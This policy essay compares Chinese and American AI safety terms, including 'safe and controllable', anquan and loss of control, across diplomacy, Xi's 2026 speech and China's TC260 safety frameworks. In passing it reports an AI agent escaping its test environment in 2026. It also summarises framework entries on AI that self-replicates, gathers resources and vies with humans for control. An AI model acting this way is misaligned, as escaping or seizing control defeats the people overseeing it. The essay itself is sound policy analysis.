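# Shared AI safety vocabulary in Chinese and American policy

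## The problem and the basic words

China and the United States are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Their governments compete over the technology, and officials on both sides say publicly that it carries serious risks. These include misuse by terrorists and criminals, ordinary malfunctions, and loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In November 2026 President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Washington expected to exchange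 methods "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two statements sound alike, but it is harder to tell whether they mean the same thing or how each sounds to the other side. Much depends on framing, the choice of words that presents an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. The same AI accident can be described as an engineering fault, a breach of national security or a setback in a contest between states. Some framings let both governments act on a danger, while others give one of them a reason to distrust the speaker or to develop AI faster.

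### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. People in a Track 2 meeting can try out a term without binding anybody. This makes the format useful for new vocabulary, but a term's use there is weak evidence that a government accepts it. In 2026, Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in Track 1 dialogues with China and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work. Each rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, while the Track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly all twelve. A poll of thirteen people, found mostly through one researcher's contacts, cannot settle much, but it gives a reason not to assume that officials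 are as interested in a topic as experts are.

After a Track 1 meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of what happened, which doesn't need the other side's approval. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two readouts of the first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. Both governments called the talks constructive, but the US expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to US restrictions such as export controls on AI chips. The two governments sometimes even use different names for the technology. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese State Council announced a dialogue on "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. A readout is good evidence of the words a government will use in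 public, but much weaker evidence that the other government agreed to them.

China and the United States have had few official contacts on AI. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Bletchley Declaration. Geopolitechs covers the contacts in Geneva, Lima and Beijing, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the results from Washington.

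- Bletchley, England, November 2023: both countries sign a declaration that advanced AI could do serious harm and that reducing the danger takes cooperation.
- Geneva, 14 May 2024: officials hold the first government-to-government dialogue on AI and issue no joint statement.
- Lima, November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
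- Beijing, 13–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to start a new government dialogue on AI.
- Washington, 23–25 September 2026: Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet during an Asia-Pacific summit, and both governments afterwards speak of human control, in different terms.

Talks between the two countries on AI have produced little so far. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the results of the Geneva process modest. By mid-2026 the Lima sentence was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva channel had not survived the change of administration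 in Washington. The September summit added the incident channel, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

The choice of delegates has made a common vocabulary harder to reach, because a term that AI engineers would understand at once may mean little to a trade negotiator in either language. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the Geneva talks a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and they say the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In 2026 economic officials took up the subject. The trade teams of Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng also discussed AI in New York three days before Xi's visit to Washington began, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on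 AI related issues* (2026).

### Why rivals need common words

The most practical reason for a shared vocabulary is that one side may mistake the other's accident for an attack. Xiao (2026) describes this risk in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An AI system gives a false warning, misclassifies something or takes a cyber action that nobody intended. The other government sees the effect but has to guess the cause with little time, information or trust, and it may retaliate. A message that "our system malfunctioned" helps only if the recipients can tell what kind of failure the sender means, and if both governments have agreed beforehand which events call for a message. Officials who run the new incident channel will have to decide what counts as an AI incident.

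Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also points to a case from 2026. An agent built by the US company OpenAI reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it, although nobody had planned this as international cooperation.

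The two governments also need shared terms to compare safety tests. Bessent expects them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which is difficult if they disagree about which models are advanced. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo's July 2026 prediction that negotiators at the first talks would try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". Kimmel's reason for starting with definitions is that an agreement carries little weight if the two countries define its terms differently.

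A fair objection is that the trouble lies in interests, which better words will not change. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over a line set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A glossary would not have helped. Xiao also considers the main obstacles more political than technical. MacCarthy and Schonander would have each side share how it assesses and reduces a few specific risks, then act on its own judgement, without a negotiated text. But their proposal still requires "a concrete problem that both sides recognize", so it too needs some common vocabulary. Common words mainly help governments that already want to talk. In late 2026 both governments said that they did, and The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying that one purpose of the dialogue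 was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. A power station with a faulty valve and one with an unguarded gate both have an *anquan* problem, and a Chinese speaker who wants to distinguish the two has to add words.

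The phrase 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) combines "artificial intelligence" with *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. "AI safety" and "AI safety and security" are both correct translations. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, discusses a pledge with this phrase in its title that leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Most English discussion calls it an "AI safety" commitment, but the pledge's own English version uses "AI safety and security". An American researcher who reads "AI safety" will probably think of a model that goes wrong, while an American official who reads "security" may think of espionage, and quite possibly of China.

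*Anquan* can also include political security, meaning the protection of Communist Party rule. The China Media Project argues that Chinese regulators put this first in their AI standards, ahead of protecting users. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, finds that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the term for international concerns about extreme risks as well. Both can be right, since officials can add a new meaning without dropping the old one. The word alone therefore does not identify a danger, and a reader has to look at the examples and duties that a text attaches to it.

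Longer phrases have the same problem. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", Kimmel cautioned that such wording might mean protecting users or protecting domestic technology and national security against foreign threats. Other official translations render this standing policy phrase as "safe and controllable".

### How a safety message misfires

A warning about AI can be received badly even when it is translated accurately. Warnings can go wrong in three ways, and recent diplomacy has examples of each.

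If a government hears that AI could become powerful enough to escape human control, it may conclude that whoever builds such a system first will dominate, and race to be first. After the Beijing summit, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". In the same interview, which Geopolitechs reproduces, he spoke of winning the AI race. This is race language, wording that presents AI as a contest between states with a winner. In November, Bessent tied danger to the contest more directly, arguing that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither remark proves that safety warnings cause racing, because both governments have commercial and military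 reasons to race anyway, but Bessent did use a danger to argue for speed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees a trap in this, because when both countries try to make themselves safe by getting ahead in technology, both may end up less safe.

A warning may also sound like a plea for the rival to slow down. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade". A Chinese commentator in Asia Times similarly accused Washington of using the talks to promote rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations. The suspicion has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development,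 along with modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because Chinese officials would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back their industry. Washington also worries that safety measures could hold it back. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

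Finally, governments may sign a safety message for show. Kimmel observes that both may want another result to announce after a difficult summit, or the image of a responsible power. Kimmel's example is the 2015 promise by both governments not to carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The promise sounded firm, but it depended on judging intent, which neither side trusted the other to do, and it did not last.

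### Four tests for a common term

A term that can carry a safety concern between the two governments without these failures has to pass four tests:

1. Both governments use it, or could use it without abandoning a position they have taken.
2. It points to the same danger in Chinese and in English.
3. It does not imply that AI brings strategic advantage, or that one side gains when the other is careful.
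4. Officials can turn it into something checkable, such as a test with a stated threshold or a duty to report a defined kind of incident.

Each requires different evidence. Official texts and readouts in both languages can show that governments use a term. Whether they *could* use one is a matter of judgement, though there are clues. Cai, for instance, says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States defines alone, so a term introduced through such a framework is less likely to be accepted, however sensible its definition. Checking whether a term names the same danger in both languages means comparing definitions and examples, since a dictionary entry that translates *anquan* as "safety" is not enough to show this. Implied advantage is the hardest to assess because it depends on what listeners suspect, and the same words may be accepted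 from a scientist but not from a treasury secretary.

The Shenzhen meeting shows that both governments can use a term without making clear what anyone could check. Xi and Bessent both spoke of human control. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how this would work.

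The tests also conflict with one another. A broad phrase is easy to adopt because each government can read its own meaning into it, but that also means it may not identify a particular danger or commit anyone to anything. As negotiators define the phrase more precisely, it becomes easier to check but harder for both governments to accept.

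## "Safe and controllable" in Chinese official texts

Chinese regulators applied the phrase 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable") to bank computers several years before officials made it a principle for AI. Its second half, 可控, means "can be controlled", but neither the Chinese phrase nor the English translation specifies who should control what. Officials may mean political control, so that a technology does not disturb public order or Party rule. They may mean cybersecurity, so that outsiders cannot get into a system or shut it down. "Controllable" can also refer to a domestic supply that no foreign government can cut off. In a text on AI, it may mean that people can direct the AI system and stop it when it goes wrong.

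As with *anquan* on its own, readers can often tell these meanings apart by the noun the phrase describes and the duties that follow it. For example, a demand to see a product's source code suggests cybersecurity, while a plan to develop Chinese chips suggests supply. Motive is harder to infer, because an official who fears foreign spies and one who wants to keep out foreign sellers may write the same inspection rule.

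### Bank computers and the "buy Chinese" complaint

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government departments issued an opinion on the use of "secure and controllable" technology in banks. Detailed guidelines for 2014 and 2015 followed on 26 December, according to *China banking IT regulation tightened up* by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) reported that the guidelines required the filing of source code, the human-readable text of a program. Inspectors can search source code for hidden functions, so this requirement fits the cybersecurity reading of the phrase.

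The timing also fits a concern with security, since roughly 18 months earlier Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had disclosed that American spy agencies planted code in exported technology. But Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash*, which gives this background, also explained that "secure and controllable" covered both products that companies developed in China and products whose source code they had shown to Chinese inspectors. Developing a product in China does not make its code safe, so the first half of the definition is about supply.

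Foreign companies feared the supply reading most. Thirty-one trade associations (2015), mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, wrote to the Communist Party's leading group for cyberspace affairs on 13 April 2015. They said the guidelines required products that were "secure and controllable" or Chinese-developed or Chinese-controlled. They acknowledged that security was one of the stated reasons, but pointed to language in the policies about developing strategic industries. They also argued that keeping out foreign technology would make Chinese networks less secure. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons likewise saw a preference for domestic vendors in the rules, "though not in an express manner". They inferred it from the surrounding provisions and their likely effect, as the phrase alone would not have supported it.

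The regulators suspended the guidelines in a notice that bears the same date as the letter, so the letter can hardly have been the cause, though some of the associations had been lobbying for months. Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, told foreign trade groups that parts of the guidelines did not fit China's "national principles and positions", according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. (USITO represents American technology companies in China and had signed the letter.)

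Both governments then made general commitments in writing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) from Xi's September visit records a commitment that cybersecurity rules for commercial sectors would not "unnecessarily" restrict purchases based on nationality. The November *U.S. Fact Sheet* (2015) from the Office of the US Trade Representative records that China would open a revised draft of the bank guidelines to public comment, and that banks in both countries could buy technology from any country. This second document translates the guidelines' title as "safe and controllable", where the associations had written "secure and controllable", so the English translation varied long before anyone applied the phrase to AI.

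In *Regulatory Barriers to Digital Trade in China, and Costs to US Firms*, testimony to a US congressional commission in June 2015, Sacks (2015) found several aims behind China's new technology rules. The leadership genuinely feared foreign surveillance after Snowden, wanted to build up Chinese industry, and was trying to protect data as online commerce grew. Chinese officials and companies did not all agree. Some companies worried that local suppliers lagged in security and that favoring them would expose Chinese networks. There may therefore be no single answer to whether "safe and controllable" meant security or protectionism, since different officials could support the same rule for different reasons.

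### The link with "indigenous and controllable"

The phrase remained in use after the suspension of the bank guidelines. China's National Security Law of 2015 called for "secure and controllable" technology in crucial sectors, and multinational companies feared that officials could use the wording to make them build back doors, which let a third party into a system, according to the Benton Institute's *Jitters in Tech World Over New Chinese Security Law*. While working on the Cybersecurity Law, which China adopted in November 2016, legislators added the similar phrase "secure and trustworthy" to describe network products, as DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* shows. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) Foreign business groups objected again. Zhao told reporters that people who took such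 phrases as signs of trade protectionism were showing "a kind of prejudice", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Zhao also gave the critics some of their best evidence. USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* summarises remarks in which he equated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable". The last is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), the usual phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Zhao's list did not include 安全可控, but it did include similar terms that Chinese officials were using for much the same purpose. Foreign sellers had reason to worry if all of these terms meant "indigenous and controllable".

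Zhao's position was more defensible in Chinese than it sounds in English. *Zizhu* can mean "indigenous" or "independent", as DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains for the related slogan 自主创新, "indigenous innovation". An indigenous product has to be Chinese, but a buyer of a foreign product might still be independent if it can inspect, repair and run the product without the seller's help. Zhao argued along these lines in defending China's security reviews of technology. According to USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime*, he said that the reviews applied equally to every country and that the Snowden affair showed how technologically advanced states could manipulate systems through the products they sold. On that view, a bank does not control a computer that a foreign agency can access. Zhao also said the requirements covered only products for critical infrastructure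 that might affect national security.

Other Chinese officials and analysts were blunter, and in practice treated American systems as the opposite of controllable ones. In written testimony to the same commission, Webster recalled that Chinese media had labeled American firms with a deep presence in China's networks the "eight guardian warriors", and that security-minded officials and analysts spoke of "secure and controllable" systems in contrast.

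The USTR still raises this complaint in its *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), which lists "Secure and Controllable ICT Policies" among its specific trade concerns. An American trade official who sees the phrase in a Chinese text on AI may already know it as the name of a trade barrier.

### From bank computers to AI

Early Chinese writing on AI kept the supply meaning. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives extracts from a white paper on AI security by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The white paper recommends national research projects for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, and a plan to solve the "stranglehold" problem, the ability of foreign suppliers to cut China off. Elsewhere, it recommends that regulators keep the effects of new technology on industry and society "within the controllable range".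 Here, "controllable" refers to regulation, regardless of the supplier's nationality.

In June 2019 a national expert committee used the phrase differently in its eight governance principles for AI. Under the principle headed 安全可控, it asked developers to make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and better able to resist interference. The committee also wanted China to develop the capacity to assess and manage AI safety. The principle does not depend on where a system comes from. The phrase is best read here as control of the AI system itself, with some cybersecurity included in the call for resistance to interference.

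The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, splits the phrase into separate qualities and calls for AI that is more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable. It also calls for AI to remain under human control. It still raises supply as a concern, but in a separate sentence that objects to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain.

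The division is clearest in the official summary of Xi's remarks on AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. On chips and basic software, he called for hardware and software systems that are 自主可控 (indigenous and controllable). On risk, he called for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). Because the summary uses a separate phrase for domestic supply, "controllable" in the passage on risk is less likely to be a disguised instruction to buy Chinese. This does not prove that every Chinese ministry keeps the two phrases apart, and the think tank's white paper did not.

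Neither the 2019 principle nor the April 2025 summary uses the stronger term 失控 (loss of control). Xi warned of loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. Arcesati made this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, and added that outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions. Xi may therefore have used words that the summaries omit.

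### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The July speech is better material because both governments can read all of it. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026) has the official English under each paragraph of the Chinese. Xinhua's separate English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), has the same wording for every phrase in the table.

| Chinese | Official English | More literal English |
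|---|---|---|
| 确保安全可控 | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" | ensure safety (or security) and controllability |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | safe (or secure), reliable, controllable |
| 防范失控的措施 | "measures to forestall loss of control" | measures to guard against loss of control |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | risks from within and derived risks |
| 泛化国家安全概念 | "overstretching the national security concept" | generalising the concept of national security |

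The short phrase comes in the heading of Xi's second point. The Chinese heading has no subject and reads, roughly, "strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and controllability". The translators had to say what should be controllable and chose AI. The choice is reasonable, because Xi's next sentence describes AI as a trusted tool for humanity, but it makes the English more definite than the Chinese.

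Later, describing China's own record, Xi used the longer form from the April 2025 session. The word 可靠 means "reliable", but the English is "safe, secure and controllable". The translators either used two English words for *anquan* and dropped "reliable", or turned "reliable" into "secure". This loss matters for a conversation about safety tests because engineers on both sides routinely measure reliability. The translators also changed the start of the sentence, where Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of equal weight.

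Xi used the word *anquan* nine times in the speech. The English version has only "secure" or "security" for seven of these. "Safe" and "safety" appear only in the sentence about China's own record, each time next to "secure" or "security". Someone who reads only the English will think the speech is mostly about security.

"Loss of control" (失控) is the easiest of the phrases to translate. Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against it, and the official English is close to this. Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, and thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. That reading is uncertain because Xi did not say what would get out of control, and the Chinese could also refer to the technology's development as a whole.

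One phrase near the end of a long speech is also easy to overinterpret. The overseas edition of People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed a news summary along with the full Chinese text (Xi (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*). The summary goes straight from Xi's offers to developing countries to his closing promise of cooperation, skipping the sentence on loss of control. The edition also carries a statement by the conference's chair, which calls for AI to stay under human control but contains neither 失控 nor 安全可控. It uses 可控 only for data, which should be "manageable, controllable and traceable".

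The chair's statement helps explain Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks", because its paragraph on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, uses the same two Chinese words. It calls on developers to improve agents' 内生 safety, the safety built into the system, and to deal with the 衍生 risks that come from applying them. Xi's terms therefore seem to separate faults inside an AI system from harms that follow from its use. The translation "secondary" can mislead, because in English it can mean "less important", which 衍生 does not.

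This distinction is the best evidence in the speech that "controllable" refers at least partly to the AI system itself. Arcesati reads it as a sign that Xi may be concerned about safety flaws in model design, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) in the way that AI safety researchers abroad do. An essay published in the Party's leading theory journal a day before the speech seemed to favour a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

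The measures Xi listed under his second point also help to identify what "safe and controllable" means. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and the prevention of malicious use. These fit a reading of the phrase as control over AI systems and the people who use them. The passage gives little support to the domestic-supply reading, since it doesn't mention chips or self-reliance, and Xi had encouraged open source and international sharing in his previous point. Political control is harder to rule out, because Xi did not define the "abuses" that governments should prevent, and a Chinese regulator could include forbidden speech among them.

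### National security in the same passage

Xi ended his second point by saying that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not place one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but American officials will probably think of their own export controls on AI chips, which Chinese diplomats criticised at the Geneva talks in 2024.

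The Chinese and American governments have each accused the other of stretching the idea of security, and each thinks its own use is legitimate. In 2015 the accusation came from the American side, when companies said that Chinese regulators were using security as cover for industrial policy and gave "secure and controllable" as their main example. At the summit that September, both governments promised to limit their national security reviews of foreign investment to real security concerns and "not to generalize the scope" to economic issues, according to the White House fact sheet. The Chinese verb translated as "overstretching" in Xi's speech, 泛化, literally means "generalize".

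If someone borrows "secure and controllable" from this speech, American officials will probably read the sentences around it. An AI safety researcher can accept everything Xi said about monitoring and emergency response without taking a view on export controls, but this is harder for a US official, because endorsing the whole passage would mean endorsing its complaint about those controls.

### What the specialists make of the wording

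Writing in the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses more on how prominently Xi placed the risks than on how he defined them. Lu observes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or briefly alongside other topics, whereas in July Xi gave "inherent and secondary" risks and early warning a prominent place. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models now being close to the frontier, which means a government that wants to lead on AI has to engage with dangers that worry other countries. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

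Some of the wording Lu noticed had already appeared in the April 2025 summary, including the trio of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response and the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". Chinese leaders' speeches reuse approved wording, so a repeated phrase is good evidence of settled policy but not of new concern. The wording added in July, an explicit mention of loss of control in AI and the pair "inherent and secondary", is more informative. The top leader used it before an international audience, which supports Lu's view that the subject has risen in importance, though it does not show what Xi personally fears.

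Kimmel extends the warning about differing definitions to "safety", "security" and "reliability", and draws a comparison with cybersecurity. The bank guidelines are an example of one phrase serving two aims. The warning is too strong if applied to the July speech alone, because Xi tied "controllable" to risk monitoring and human control. But negotiators remember earlier uses of the phrase, and an agreement that used it without a definition would let a Chinese ministry apply whichever meaning suited it.

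The Chinese authorities' next actions would be better evidence of intent than more study of the speech. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to faster technical research on safety or to tighter regulation of the industry. Some actions would still be ambiguous. For example, media reports suggest that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, but Arcesati cannot tell whether the discussion comes from concern about alignment or a wish to stop Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

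### How the phrase does on the four tests

The phrase is poorly suited to use by both governments. Chinese leaders have used 安全可控 and its variants for years, so Beijing would concede nothing by including them in a joint text. But in American trade documents, "secure and controllable" is the name of a Chinese policy that Washington opposes. US negotiators could accept "safe and controllable AI systems" without contradicting that position, but they would have to explain to US trade officials why the wording was harmless in this case.

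The phrase "safe and controllable" does not reliably refer to the same danger in Chinese and English. It has referred to spyware in bank computers, dependence on foreign chips and AI systems that people cannot direct. Naming what should be controlled removes much of the ambiguity. "AI systems that their operators can control" is hard to read as a purchasing rule in either language. "Loss of control" (失控) is already more precise, because nobody uses it to mean that a product comes from abroad, and Xi has now used it about AI in public.

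"Safe and controllable" avoids describing AI as a race for advantage, but its history is a problem. Because of the bank rules and the link with 自主可控, American listeners may suspect that the side calling for controllable technology wants to sell its own. Xi's remark about overstretching security gives them another reason to see the phrase as a position in the trade dispute. "Loss of control" has less of this history, though it can still encourage racing.

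The bank guidelines came closest to setting requirements that officials could check. An inspector can establish whether a company has filed source code, which was among the duties American companies disliked most. The AI texts are gentler but much vaguer. The 2019 principle lists qualities that engineers could test, such as resistance to interference, but sets no thresholds, and Xi called for emergency response in his speech without saying what counts as an emergency. A joint text that used "controllable" would need to add such detail, for instance by requiring developers to show that operators can halt an AI agent within a stated time.

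## China's safety frameworks and its global action plan

China has published two versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, 1.0 and 2.0, which list specific dangers and describe them in detail. These lists are more informative than a phrase such as "safe and controllable" because each entry has to describe something that could happen. The frameworks are mainly for Chinese readers. In July 2025, between the two versions, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which is addressed to other countries but contains little detail about dangers.

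### Who issued the frameworks, and for whom

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. It published version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre on 15 September 2025. Both bodies work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second version also drew on leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

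Neither version of the framework is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first a governance "toolbox", and the regulator describes the second as a technical document. The closest American equivalent is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect.

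The lists would deserve less weight if they were written for foreigners, since such a text may be mostly diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer judge version 2.0 to be mainly for a domestic audience, although both versions came with an official English translation and the first opens with the aim of promoting consensus among governments. The regulator released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different initiative. The lists are therefore reasonable evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about, but not of the government's priorities. Control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and a danger listed in the framework may rank far below censorship in practice.

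### The dangers in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sets out principles, risks, technical measures, governance measures, and guidelines for developers, service providers and two kinds of user. It lists 26 risks and matches each with countermeasures in a table at the end. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from models, data and AI systems and include unexplained decisions, false output and poisoned training data. The other thirteen arise in use, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

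The document's Chinese title uses the single word *anquan*, which the English title translates as "safety". In the text, the official translators used "security" for supply chains and computing infrastructure, and "safety and security" for some tests.

TC260 put loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI, next to discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The entry, headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries "to seize control from humans". An American engineer would probably look for this entry among the inherent risks, because a model can have unintended aims before anyone uses it. The proposed countermeasure is emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors, which would do little about a model that escapes from a laboratory.

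The phrase "loss of control" itself appears in a different entry, where TC260 lists it with degraded performance and interruptions as something that misuse or an outside attack could cause in areas such as transport and energy.

TC260 warned of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to build, obtain or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. TC260 said developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training and improve their ability to trace the end uses of their systems.

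In its entry on foreign supply, TC260 says that "certain countries" may use "unilateral coercive measures", including export restrictions, to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". It names no country, but US controls on AI chips fit the description. TC260 classes this as an inherent risk, although another government's trade policy is not a property of the technology. The same document says that anyone supplying AI models abroad should comply with export control requirements, so TC260 does not object to all export controls.

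### What changed in version 2.0

Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small open-source models that are cheap to run. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies three main changes: a third group of risks, a system for grading risks by severity, and guidelines arranged by stage of an AI system's life. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 also had three groups of risks, but the official text has only two.

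TC260 calls the new group "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These include lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The group is partly a rearrangement, since version 1.0 already mentioned employment and the social order under ethics.

In his July 2026 speech, Xi spoke of "inherent" and "secondary" (literally "derived") risks, which closely match the framework's "inherent" and "derivative" groups. Geopolitechs places AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control among the derivative risks. If Xi was using the framework's categories, the "secondary" risks in the official English version of his speech may include this loss of control, the most extreme danger on the list.

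The loss-of-control entry changed little. In the English that Jiang quotes, it still covers outside resources, self-replication, self-awareness and the pursuit of power. The new text adds the possibility of sudden "leaps" in intelligence and describes a risk of AI "vying with humanity for control," where the earlier text described AI attempting to seize control.

Version 2.0 makes a larger change to what TC260 recommends. It adds a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix calls for a control system at "critical stages" so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, Version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would let people cut off an AI system quickly. An inspector could test whether such a switch works, which makes it more useful in an agreement than a general promise of control.

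According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Wang's commentary appeared on the regulator's website, so it is closer to an official explanation than to independent praise. Version 1.0 already included the danger, though, and version 2.0 mainly gave it more prominence and a more concrete response. Sheehan and Singer also point out that, for the Party, a loss of human control over AI would mean losing its own control as well.

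The weapons entry now explains how the danger arises. AI developers train models on broad data that may include basic weapons knowledge, and some systems can also look up outside documents while answering. The official English version calls this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. Here, "loss of control" refers to the uncontrolled spread of knowledge, and the concern is its use by terrorists and extremists.

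In the two versions, "loss of control" can refer to a failing transport system, a terrorist with instructions for making a weapon, or an AI system that resists its operators. A joint text would need to state who has lost control of what. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in Chinese literature.

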